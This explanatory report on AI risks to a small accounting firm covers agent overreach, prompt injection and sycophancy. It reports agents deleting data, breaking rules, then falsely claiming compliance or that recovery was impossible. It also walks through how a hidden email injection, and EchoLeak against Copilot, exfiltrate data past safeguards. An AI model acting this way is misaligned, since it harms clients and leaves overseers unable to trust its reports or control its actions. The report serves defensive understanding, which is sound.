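The agent that archived the tax authority's notice harmed its own firm, and there is a real precedent for that. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, whose customers create software by describing what they want. By Lemkin's public account, he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

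Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized. The company began automatically separating the database an agent experiments on from the one a business depends on, and it worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These fixes make that accident much less likely for Replit's customers. They are harder to copy in an office, because the accounting firm's agent is useful only if it works on the real mailbox.

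Models have also improved a lot since mid-2025, so the Replit case is poor evidence of what a current model would do. The false statement about the backup remains more relevant than the rest of the case. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

### How often current models overstep

Sadon and colleagues came closest to testing ordinary office work. In October 2026 they ran 19 current models three times each on 41 tasks in simulated companies, with realistic versions of products such as Salesforce, Slack and the customer-support system Zendesk. Software flagged possible violations, and a person read every flagged run and decided whether it contained one. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40% contained a violation. The four best models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had rates of 22 to 24%.

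The 40% covers several kinds of failure. The most common was a false claim about an action or a record, which occurred in 290 runs, or about one in eight. In another 266 runs, the agent followed text that the researchers had planted to mislead it, which is a separate problem. Sensitive information went to the wrong audience in 249 runs, so the frameworks' concern about leakage is justified, although here the agent itself leaked the information. Only 13 runs involved actions that a stated policy forbade, which is the category closest to the gym case. Almost all of those were attempts to delete records that the company had to keep.

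These figures are more useful for comparing failures than for estimating how often an agent will fail on a normal day. Every task except a few harmless variants contained something that could lead the agent astray, and the constant refusals created many chances to make a false claim. The benchmark also runs on a commercial product, Era by Eon. The results suggest that an owner is much more likely to receive a false report than to lose a set of records.

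A low violation rate can also mislead a buyer. Amazon's Nova Pro had one of the four lowest violation rates, but it completed only 30 of its 122 answered runs correctly, the fewest of any model. GPT-6 Astra completed 88 of 123 correctly.

Lee and colleagues built 97 workplace scenarios, set in seven invented organizations, in which an agent could not fully complete its task without breaking a rule. For example, a payment might lack an approval, or the company might have to preserve certain mailboxes for a lawsuit. The right response was to do part of the work, stop and report back. When the rule appeared only in an internal document, the twelve models broke it in 32.2% of runs on average. The figure rose to 43.6% when the agent had instructions to finish the task and the program sent it back to work each time it stopped early.

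"Leave no messages waiting at the end of the day" is a similar instruction. In half of the cases where the agent broke the rule only under extra pressure, it did so before the program had sent any reminder, so the opening instructions were enough to cause this.

Many of the agents then hid what they had done. Another AI model examined a sample of 178 violations, all from tasks on which the same agent had followed the rule without the added pressure. In 60 of them, the agent's final report falsely stated that it had complied. One agent published a service announcement without the required sign-off, notifying 6,412 simulated email subscribers, and then listed the announcement as a draft awaiting approval. But Lee and colleagues tested only open models, which anyone can download, not the leading commercial ones that most small firms would use.

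Pochampally cites a third test, AuthorizationBench, which has 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Agents running on four models exceeded theirs in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. They overstepped more often under ordinary pressure to finish than under prompt injection, which suggests that a firm can't treat unrequested actions as mainly a problem of outside attackers.

The lowest rates of overreach come from the most realistic study design. Lim and Neo took 100 real programming sessions, cut each one partway through and had an AI model continue as the user, steering toward situations in which an agent might overreach. Across 900 continuations, three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a ten-point scale of overreach, where 1 is the least concerning, and about seven in ten continuations scored exactly 1. In one scenario, the agent's own login failed and a colleague's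 was in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of every 100 sessions.

This is reassuring about serious overreach, at least in programming. No comparable study covers small offices, and a low rate could still matter there because agents handle so many tasks. If the mailbox agent handled 100 messages a day and mishandled one in a thousand, it would make a mistake about every two working weeks, and it might leave the mistake out of its reports.

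### Are these just software faults or bad instructions?

A skeptic could say that none of this needs a new category of risk, since the gym had faulty software, Bird asked a loose question, and businesses have always dealt with bugs and vague requests. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the case was a "textbook alignment failure", but that the real risk was the fragile software, whose flaw the AI had merely found faster than a person would.

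Some incidents do look like plain bugs. In early 2026, Chris Boyd, an OpenClaw user in North Carolina, gave the program access to his text messages, and it sent more than 500 to him and his wife, and others to random contacts. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) includes the verdict that the tool was "half-baked". That account can be explained without reference to goals.

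The benchmarks allow a fairer test because they change the model while keeping the software and instructions almost the same. The choice of model made a large difference, which it would not have done if faulty systems and careless wording explained everything. In Lee and colleagues' tests, models under pressure to finish broke a rule in a document in 1.0% to 89.7% of runs, depending on the model. Sadon and colleagues' rates ranged from 22% to 55%, and Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

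Developers also describe the problem as a trait of their models. Lim and Neo recount that Moonshot reported "excessive proactiveness" in Kimi K3 and speculated that training on long tasks had caused it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes went beyond the user's authorization to keep a task running. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the top companies would usually reject the kind of behavior Bird described. That may well be true of an act as blatant as removing a stranger from a waitlist, since forbidden actions were rare in Sadon and colleagues' tests. Even so, Steinberger is conceding that the model matters.

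The evidence better supports the objection about bad instructions. When the user stated the rule directly, the models Lee and colleagues tested broke it in only 4.7% of runs, or 8.5% under pressure to finish. Three models that Pochampally tested on explicit written policies followed them almost perfectly. *Overeager Coding Agents* has a similar result from about 7,500 runs on harmless programming tasks. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), which summarizes that work, the coding agent Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the prompt stated what it was authorized to do. Without that statement, the rate of unrequested actions was 17.1%.

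An owner should therefore put the important limits in the instruction itself, which costs nothing. A staff handbook is a poor substitute, even if the agent can open it. In Lee and colleagues' runs under pressure, the agent had the rule in front of it before 98.3% of the violations of document rules. In 89% of a judged sample, it had written the rule in its reasoning before breaking it.

Even a direct prohibition does not always work. When Lim and Neo added one to the project's standing instructions, two of the three models they tested completely stopped overriding protected files, but Kimi K3 still sometimes did it. An owner also cannot rely on the agent to ask first. All ten models Pochampally tested checked with the user less often when doing a task than when judging someone else's proposed action. One model checked 47.5% of the time when judging but 4.2% when doing the task.

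Clear instructions also require the owner to foresee the problem. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) starts from the observation that users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer it from context. The office manager could easily think to write "never delete a client's file", but Bird would have had to tell a booking assistant not to remove other people from the queue, which few people would think to tell a human assistant.

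## How does prompt injection get past a data policy?

An agent can also act on an instruction from a stranger. Prompt injection often leaks data, the harm that small-business frameworks cover best, but this can happen without any employee mishandling data.

### One stream of text

When the accounting firm's mailbox agent opens an email, its program adds the message to the same document that holds the agent's instructions. The model processes all of it as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. The program can label where the email starts and ends, but the labels are text too, and how well they keep the model from treating the email as instructions depends on its training.

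In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Many websites used to build those commands by inserting whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor could type part of a command into the "name" box and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database can't run the text as a command.

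A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Inside the model, David C wrote, "there is only ever 'next token'". A receptionist also reads both instructions and junk mail, but knows which messages come from the boss. The model has to infer this from the wording and position of the text, and an attacker controls the wording.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker types into the AI system. For example, a visitor might get a shop's website chatbot to promise a refund that the shop doesn't offer.

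An attacker doesn't need access to the system to carry out an indirect injection. David C's example is a recruitment tool that scores applicants' CVs. A candidate adds hidden text instructing the tool to approve the CV for interview, and the tool does so. Any small firm that uses AI to screen applicants could face this.

Access control can help against direct prompt injection, because a firm can decide who may log in to its chatbot. It helps much less against indirect injection. Even if the firm strictly limits who can use its mailbox agent, strangers can still send the agent text by email.

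### A supplier's email, step by step

Suppose a criminal learns from a builder's website that the accounting firm keeps the builder's books. The attack might go like this:

1. The criminal emails the shared mailbox, posing as the firm's stationery supplier, with a dull question about an unpaid invoice. Further down, in type that a person would overlook, the criminal adds a passage meant for the agent. It describes a routine office procedure that involves attaching the builder's latest tax return to the reply.
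2. The spam filter finds no malware and no suspicious link, so it delivers the message.
3. The agent opens the email, and its program adds all the text, visible or not, to the model's document.
4. The model might well ignore the passage. This time it treats the passage as part of the job and requests the builder's folder.
5. The program checks whether the agent may open client folders. It may, because clients ask for documents every day, so the program returns the tax return.
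6. The model writes a polite answer about the invoice and attaches the return. The program sends the reply from the firm's own address and archives the conversation.
7. At the end of the day, the office manager reads that the agent answered a supplier's question about an invoice.

The agent's log would also look normal, because it would show the agent's own account opening a folder and sending an email, as it does all day. The joint guidance on agents from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partner agencies describes a similar problem, in which an attacker works through a trusted agent, the logs look legitimate, and the organization takes longer to notice.

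### Did anyone break a rule?

A client's tax return belongs on the never-paste list in TC Computer Consulting's two-page policy. But the agent opened the return from the firm's own files, using an approved tool that had permission to handle client documents, so no employee pasted it anywhere.

The policy's other rules don't help much. The review rule didn't apply because no person pressed "send", and two-step login didn't block anything because nobody used a stolen password. No one knows of a mistake to report until the builder complains.

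A never-paste list also stops only the firm's secrets from going into an AI tool, so it doesn't block an injection, which arrives in text written by someone outside the firm. An accountant who pastes a supplier's contract into the staff chatbot and asks for a summary breaks no rule, even if the contract contains a hidden instruction to leave out the cancellation fee.

This route deserves some attention even with recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test the company published, but was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weak spot as text that staff paste in themselves.

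### The powers that make theft possible

The supplier's email worked because the agent could read text from strangers, open private files and send messages out. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025) that any system with all three abilities is open to the same kind of theft.

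Taking away one of the agent's powers blocks the theft, but usually makes the agent less useful. An agent that handles only requests typed by staff gives the criminal no way to reach it, but it can't answer the mail. If the agent writes drafts and a person sends them, that person has a chance to spot a tax return attached to a note about stationery. Closing the client folders helps less than one might expect, because the mailbox itself is full of clients' private information.

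An attacker who wants to do damage rather than steal data only needs a way to get text in front of an agent that can act. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of phishing emails that cause an agent that monitors email to download malware. An agent that can change a supplier's bank details or delete records could also do serious harm without any confidential information leaving the firm.

### EchoLeak

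In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending a single email. Copilot is an AI assistant built into programs such as Outlook and Teams, and more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The email looks like ordinary business correspondence, and nothing happens when it arrives. When an employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the attacker's email along with internal files. The model follows the instructions in the email and puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tries to load the image, which sends the details to the attacker.

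The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the email. The attacker had also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft had safeguards against each stage. One program screened incoming text for injected instructions but missed an email phrased as a request to a human colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but did not catch one way of writing them. A third control limited which sites could supply images, and the researchers got around it through a Microsoft service on the approved list.

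Copilot could not send emails on its own, so an owner checking for Willison's three powers would reasonably have concluded that it had only two. The third was a side effect of how the software displayed pictures, which no small firm could have been expected to discover.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on June 11. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that criminals had ever used the attack. EchoLeak therefore shows that the method worked on a real product, but not that any business lost data through it. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of an injection used to extract data from an AI system in commercial use. That may overstate its novelty, since Willison wrote on the day of the announcement that similar attacks had already turned up in a dozen products.

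The quick repair is a fair argument for leaving such matters to vendors, but it applies less well to the mailbox agent, which the firm bought to send documents. A vendor can patch a flaw that lets data leave the system by accident, but it can't remove the agent's ability to send documents without making the product useless.

### How often attacks succeed

Developers now publish success rates for prompt injection attacks, which vary greatly with the number of attempts an attacker gets. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the system card Anthropic released in February 2026. The Decoder reported later results, including those for Claude Opus 5, whose *System Card* (2026) Anthropic released in July. The last four rows of the table come from a general test by the security firm Gray Swan.

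| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding task, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
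| Fable 5, Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.8% |
| Mythos 5, Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.6% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |

Depending on the task, the same model did anything from resisting every attack to failing in most cases. A single rate for the model is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which tasks the testers used. The Opus 4.6 rows and the Gray Swan rows also come from different tests, so the table can't show how much of the fall since February is real progress. The drop from 5.5% to 2.0% is a fairer comparison.

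Repeated attempts help an attacker, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. If every attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt, but reaching that rate took about 200. Attacks probably succeed quickly in some situations and fail in others however often the attacker tries.

The most encouraging result came from web browsing, where none of the attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. The Decoder described the model as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. Still, if those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 described that model as the company's most robust so far on the external test.

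The Fable 5.1 results are for Anthropic's own software and include the effect of a safeguard outside the model, a classifier that can block a request and pass it to an older model instead. Another company could build a mailbox agent on the same model with weaker protection around it, so a small firm should ask its vendor for test results on the finished product.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct injections rarely worked on GPT-5.6, but attacks arriving through tools and outside content succeeded more often. The mailbox agent mostly faces these indirect attacks.

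Gray Swan also ran a large public competition in indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who reported on it, include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as well as staff of the British and American government AI institutes. Their involvement suggests that developers take the problem seriously. It also means that the testers work closely with the companies they test.

Agents did worse in Sadon and colleagues' simulated office work, where they followed planted text in nearly 12% of runs. This work is much closer to what the accounting firm does than a coding test is, though the 12% figure is not an estimate for a normal inbox.

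Email also lets attackers try repeatedly with little effort. If the 2.0% rate carried over to real mailboxes, a criminal who sent 15 messages to each of 1,000 firms that use the same agent would succeed at about 20 of them. The true number could be lower, because most criminals are less skilled than professional testers, or higher, because criminals can keep adapting their attacks to one popular product.

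### Why the flaw may never go away

David C argued that developers may never fully remove prompt injection the way they can remove SQL injection. This is because the underlying technology doesn't distinguish instructions from data. Developers add that distinction by training models to prioritize instructions, marking outside text as data and screening it for attacks. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

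Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" when an outsider tricks it into misusing its special privileges. Programmers can usually fix this flaw, but David C called language models "inherently confusable" and concluded that organizations should try to make attacks rarer and less damaging instead of waiting for a fix.

The results for Opus 5 are consistent with this argument and still matter. Without a boundary, nobody can guarantee safety, but training and safeguards can lower the failure rate. A firm might reasonably accept a small chance that its agent sends a silly reply to a supplier. The same chance of sending out a client's tax return is harder to accept, especially for accountants, whose clients trust them mainly with such records.

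David C was more skeptical of filters that block known attack phrases than of other defenses, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways. In EchoLeak, for example, the email got past Microsoft's screening, which would have caught a cruder version. David C also advised buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

Limits enforced by ordinary software are more dependable because they don't rely on the model's judgment. For example, Microsoft now removes certain links and embedded images from incoming content before Copilot processes it. Reddy and Gujral describe reported options for keeping outside messages away from Copilot in some situations, though Copilot may then miss information the employee needs.

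One simple rule, which David C credits to an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that an agent working on someone's text should have only that person's privileges. While handling the supplier's email, the mailbox agent could do only what the firm would let the supplier do, so it couldn't open the builder's folder. It could still open that folder while handling the builder's own emails, so a criminal who took over the builder's email account would get the tax return, but not the files of the firm's other clients.

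Monitoring can catch some of what remains. Attackers usually have to refine their method, so David C suggested watching for failed actions, such as an agent repeatedly trying to open something it isn't allowed to. A twelve-person firm would need its IT provider to do this. David C also wrote that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. ASD's ACSC and its partners are stricter, advising organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Under that advice, the accounting firm should not have connected its agent to client folders.

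### What small firms read about it

Specialists are still settling on a common vocabulary for these attacks. In November 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft classification that focuses on agents and includes a new index of attacks on them. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), uses the term "SI systems", short for super intelligence, for AI systems. It sorts attacks by features such as the stage at which they happen and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The supplier's email would be an attack on a system already in use, by someone who wants private data, knows little about the agent and can only send mail.

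NIST is accepting comments on the draft taxonomy until December 18 and hopes it will inform other standards and practice guides. The intended readers include people who deploy and govern these systems. That technically includes an office manager who turns on a mailbox agent, but few office managers are likely to read the draft.

Guides for small firms are much less specific. They more often reduce prompt injection to a question of permissions than to its direct form, in which a customer tricks a website chatbot. Jones IT comes closest to describing the direct form, with its concern about systems that hostile users can reach.

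Corbeels, for example, illustrates the danger with an agent that tracks marketing campaigns but can also see contracts and billing records, so anyone who steals its credentials gets all of that data. An owner with this example in mind would respond to trouble by changing passwords, which would do nothing about the supplier's email.

RSM's warning about untrusted links is more practical, but it works only when an employee chooses what the tool reads, and the mailbox agent opens every message that arrives.

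## What can a flattering model cost a small firm?

The accounting firm's staff chatbot can cost the firm money by agreeing too readily with a partner who asks it for advice, even though it produces only text and so can't archive a notice or email a tax return to a stranger.

### Flattery, invention and politeness

A simple way to detect sycophancy is to ask the same question while varying the answer the user seems to want. Suppose one partner tells the chatbot that a client can surely deduct the whole cost of a new roof this year, and the other partner is equally sure the client can't. If the chatbot agrees with both, it is being sycophantic. Making up facts is a different fault, because a chatbot can invent a tax rule regardless of what the user hopes to hear.

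Politeness and flattery are different. A chatbot can say politely that a plan will lose money, or endorse a bad plan in dry, formal language. Training may link the two, however. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 paper in *Nature* reporting that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that the word "sycophancy" traditionally describes insincerity for personal gain. A model can produce flattering answers without that motive. Batzner and colleagues also criticized researchers for measuring sycophancy without checking whether people perceive it.

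Early tests of sycophancy mostly measured agreement with factual claims. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) added "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. For example, a user might admit to having done something wrong, and the model might flatter them by disagreeing and saying they made the right choice. Many of an owner's questions invite this kind of answer because they concern the owner's own conduct and have no answer that can be looked up.

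### How training can reward agreement

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. A second model trained on those comparisons often does most of the scoring.

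In the influential early paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. Their analysis of preference data showed that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and scoring models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

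Newer work suggests that preference training is only part of the cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models, using copies the developers had released from each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues concluded that the developers' choice of training examples may matter more than what users like.

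*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two behaviors with different origins. The first, deferring to a claim in the question, appeared in every model straight after pretraining. Even then, a professor's opinion moved the models more than the opinion of someone described as usually wrong. The second is dropping a correct answer when the user objects. Models rarely did this after pretraining alone, but every later version did.

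Both studies used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so flattery may have different causes in the products a firm would buy. If the findings carry over, a developer can't solve the problem just by ignoring what users like, though giving users' approval more weight can still make it worse, as OpenAI discovered in 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

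The updated ChatGPT model praised users, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

OpenAI's automated tests found no serious problem, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model before the launch seemed to like it, though some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI decided that the users' positive reaction outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

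The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches over bad behavior even when user ratings were good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to try an optional early-access phase.

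The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. A firm that used ChatGPT that weekend could have received noticeably different advice even though nobody there had changed a setting.

OpenAI reported "significant advances" in minimizing sycophancy in GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, but GPT-4o remained available until February 2026. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, noted that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when OpenAI withdrew it.

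### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on users. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The researchers instructed half of the chatbots to treat the user's actions as justified and the other half to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the other group. They were also about 10% less willing to apologize, improve the situation or change their behavior.

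The effects were larger when 804 other participants read about a stranger's dispute, adapted from a Reddit post, and imagined themselves in the writer's place. In the version that *Science* published in March, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a similar experiment in which they told some of the 801 participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. The label made no significant difference to how much the reply changed people's judgment. A friendlier tone had made no significant difference in the earlier experiment either, which suggests that the replies' agreement, rather than their warmth, swayed people.

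People also rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they compared approval with outright disapproval. Part of the gap may have come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. The experiments also measured only what people said they intended to do, and can't show how anyone would have behaved without advice.

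*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group that got no advice, and its results are more encouraging. The researchers gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 economic tasks, such as dividing an investment or forecasting a share price. Each person first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some used an ordinary chatbot, and some used one the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic.

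The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But people who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than those who decided alone. Users also became slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the advice would push people further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it did not drive them apart.

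The two sets of experiments are compatible. Advice from a flattering chatbot may be better than none because it still includes facts and some counterarguments, and advice from a franker one may be better still. The setting could matter too, since Cheng and colleagues' participants were judging their own conduct, and people have more reason to want approval when they do that.

The studies differ more clearly on whether users want flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers suggested that existing models may already flatter users about as much as they like.

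Longer use may have a different effect. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment that assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. People generally preferred to seek advice from friends and family, but this preference was about a third of a point weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The effect is small, but it would matter if an owner began consulting a chatbot instead of the one colleague who tends to object.

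### How sycophantic are current models?

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models in 2025 and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of posts about disputes where Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Most of those models are now well out of date.

The best figures from real use in 2026 come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company sampled a million conversations from March and April and picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of these, and in 25% of the ones about relationships. The rate was 18% when people pushed back against Claude's answers, twice the rate when they didn't.

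Anthropic then used these patterns to train Claude Opus 4.7. In a test where the new model continued conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic, it was sycophantic when giving relationship advice half as often as Opus 4.6. The company cautioned that many other things had changed between the two models, so it couldn't say how much the new training had helped.

Other evidence also suggests that sycophancy isn't getting worse. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, though it noted "wet blanket" responses, the opposite fault. A chatbot's exaggerated doubts could also lose an owner money by discouraging a sensible plan.

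None of these numbers measures how often chatbots in general flatter business owners. Anthropic studied its own users and mostly used another Claude model to grade the conversations. Scores also depend on how the tester words the question. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research showing that models respond quite differently when a user asks a question instead of stating an opinion. It also raises the concern that researchers usually score sycophancy with automated judges that nobody has checked against people's perceptions.

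### Three questions from an owner

Few studies of sycophancy concern business owners, so applying these findings to a small firm takes some guesswork. One of the accounting firm's two partners might ask the chatbot about a price rise, a dispute with an employee and a doubtful tax position.

The partner writes that the firm hasn't raised its fees for three years and that a 15% rise feels about right. A sycophantic answer lists reasons why clients value the firm and includes a confident draft letter to them. A better answer also explains that revenue will fall if the firm loses clients who bring in more than about 13% of its fees, and includes a question about how many are likely to leave.

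The closest evidence is an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann. Their ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, people generally decided no worse with the chatbot than without it. The partner is therefore probably better off asking than deciding alone, but may not hear the most useful objection. This is an inference, because the participants were not setting prices for their own businesses.

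A bookkeeper files a client's return late. The partner thinks she was careless and asks a chatbot for help with a written warning. She would say that the client sent the papers two days before the deadline, but the chatbot has only the partner's account. If it agrees that she was at fault, the partner may send the warning without asking her what happened. The firm has only eight accountants and bookkeepers, so losing her would be expensive.

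The evidence on users is more worrying here. Cheng and colleagues showed that approving replies made people surer of themselves and less willing to repair a conflict. Those replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A manager might react the same way, but this is an inference, since the experiments dealt with personal disputes in which neither side employed the other. Anthropic's 25% figure for relationship advice may not apply either, because the company counted professional matters separately.

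A client has spent $60,000 replacing a roof. The chatbot says this is probably an improvement, so the client must spread the deduction over many years. The partner replies that it was surely a repair, which the client could deduct at once, and the chatbot then agrees and gives reasons. At a tax rate of 25%, the client would underpay by nearly $15,000 that year. If the tax authority objected, the client would owe the unpaid tax with interest and perhaps a penalty, and might well blame the firm.

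Researchers have measured this behavior in models many times. An older study that *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites found that asking "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models. Yao and colleagues found that when the user proposed an alternative answer, most fully trained models dropped firm answers about as often as shaky ones. A clear first answer therefore gives the partner little protection. But those were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and current commercial models may well hold up better.

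The cost to the firm is an inference in all three cases, because no study cited here followed a business from a flattering answer to a financial loss.

### Why security checks find nothing

The partner could ask all three questions without breaking any rule in TC Computer Consulting's two-page policy. The chatbot is an approved tool, the partner uses a work account with two-step login, and the questions don't need to name a client or an employee. Only the partner reviews the answers. The policy requires staff to report mistakes on the day they happen, but the partner doesn't know of any.

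The firm's records show a partner asking sensible questions and getting fluent answers, whereas prompt injection can leave something odd behind, such as a tax return attached to a note about stationery. No data has leaked, and nobody has gained unauthorized access. An IT provider who read the partner's whole conversation couldn't recognize the flattery without knowing that the chatbot would have answered differently if the partner had favored the opposite decision.

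User satisfaction doesn't help detect sycophancy, because sycophancy tends to raise it. OpenAI made the mistake of relying on user satisfaction, even with far more data than any small firm has. The partner is also unlikely to notice the slant. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments called the chatbot objective or fair about equally often whether it had approved of them or criticized them.

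The harm may also appear months later and have other plausible causes. Clients and bookkeepers leave accountants for many reasons. A tax authority may never examine the roof. Even a careful owner who reviewed the year's results would struggle to trace a bad decision back to a chatbot conversation in March.

### Don't people flatter too?

One could object that owners have always had to deal with flattery. Employees have good reason to agree with the person who pays them, and a consultant may hope for more work. A chatbot doesn't depend on the owner for a job, and it costs less than a consultant.

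The experiments partly support this reply. Flattery worked just as well when people believed a person had written it, and they trusted it more than when they believed it came from AI. An owner who relies on agreeable staff may therefore be no safer than one who relies on an agreeable chatbot.

Cheng and colleagues found that the models affirmed users more often than people did, but they compared the models mainly with Reddit users and professional advice columnists. Those people had little to lose by telling a stranger that he was wrong, much less than the firm's receptionist has to lose by telling a partner. The finding is therefore weak evidence of whether chatbots flatter owners more than employees or paid advisers do.

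Owners may also be better at discounting flattery from people than from a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users can discount sycophantic advice when they expect it. In their experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users did. A partner who has managed staff for twenty years probably knows which colleagues always agree, but may not yet know this about a chatbot.

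For a fair comparison, researchers would put the same business questions to chatbots and to the people owners consult, such as employees, accountants and consultants. They would write two versions of each question, with the owner leaning in opposite directions, and count how often the advice changed to match. The human advisers would have to believe a real client or employer was asking, since otherwise they would have no reason to flatter.

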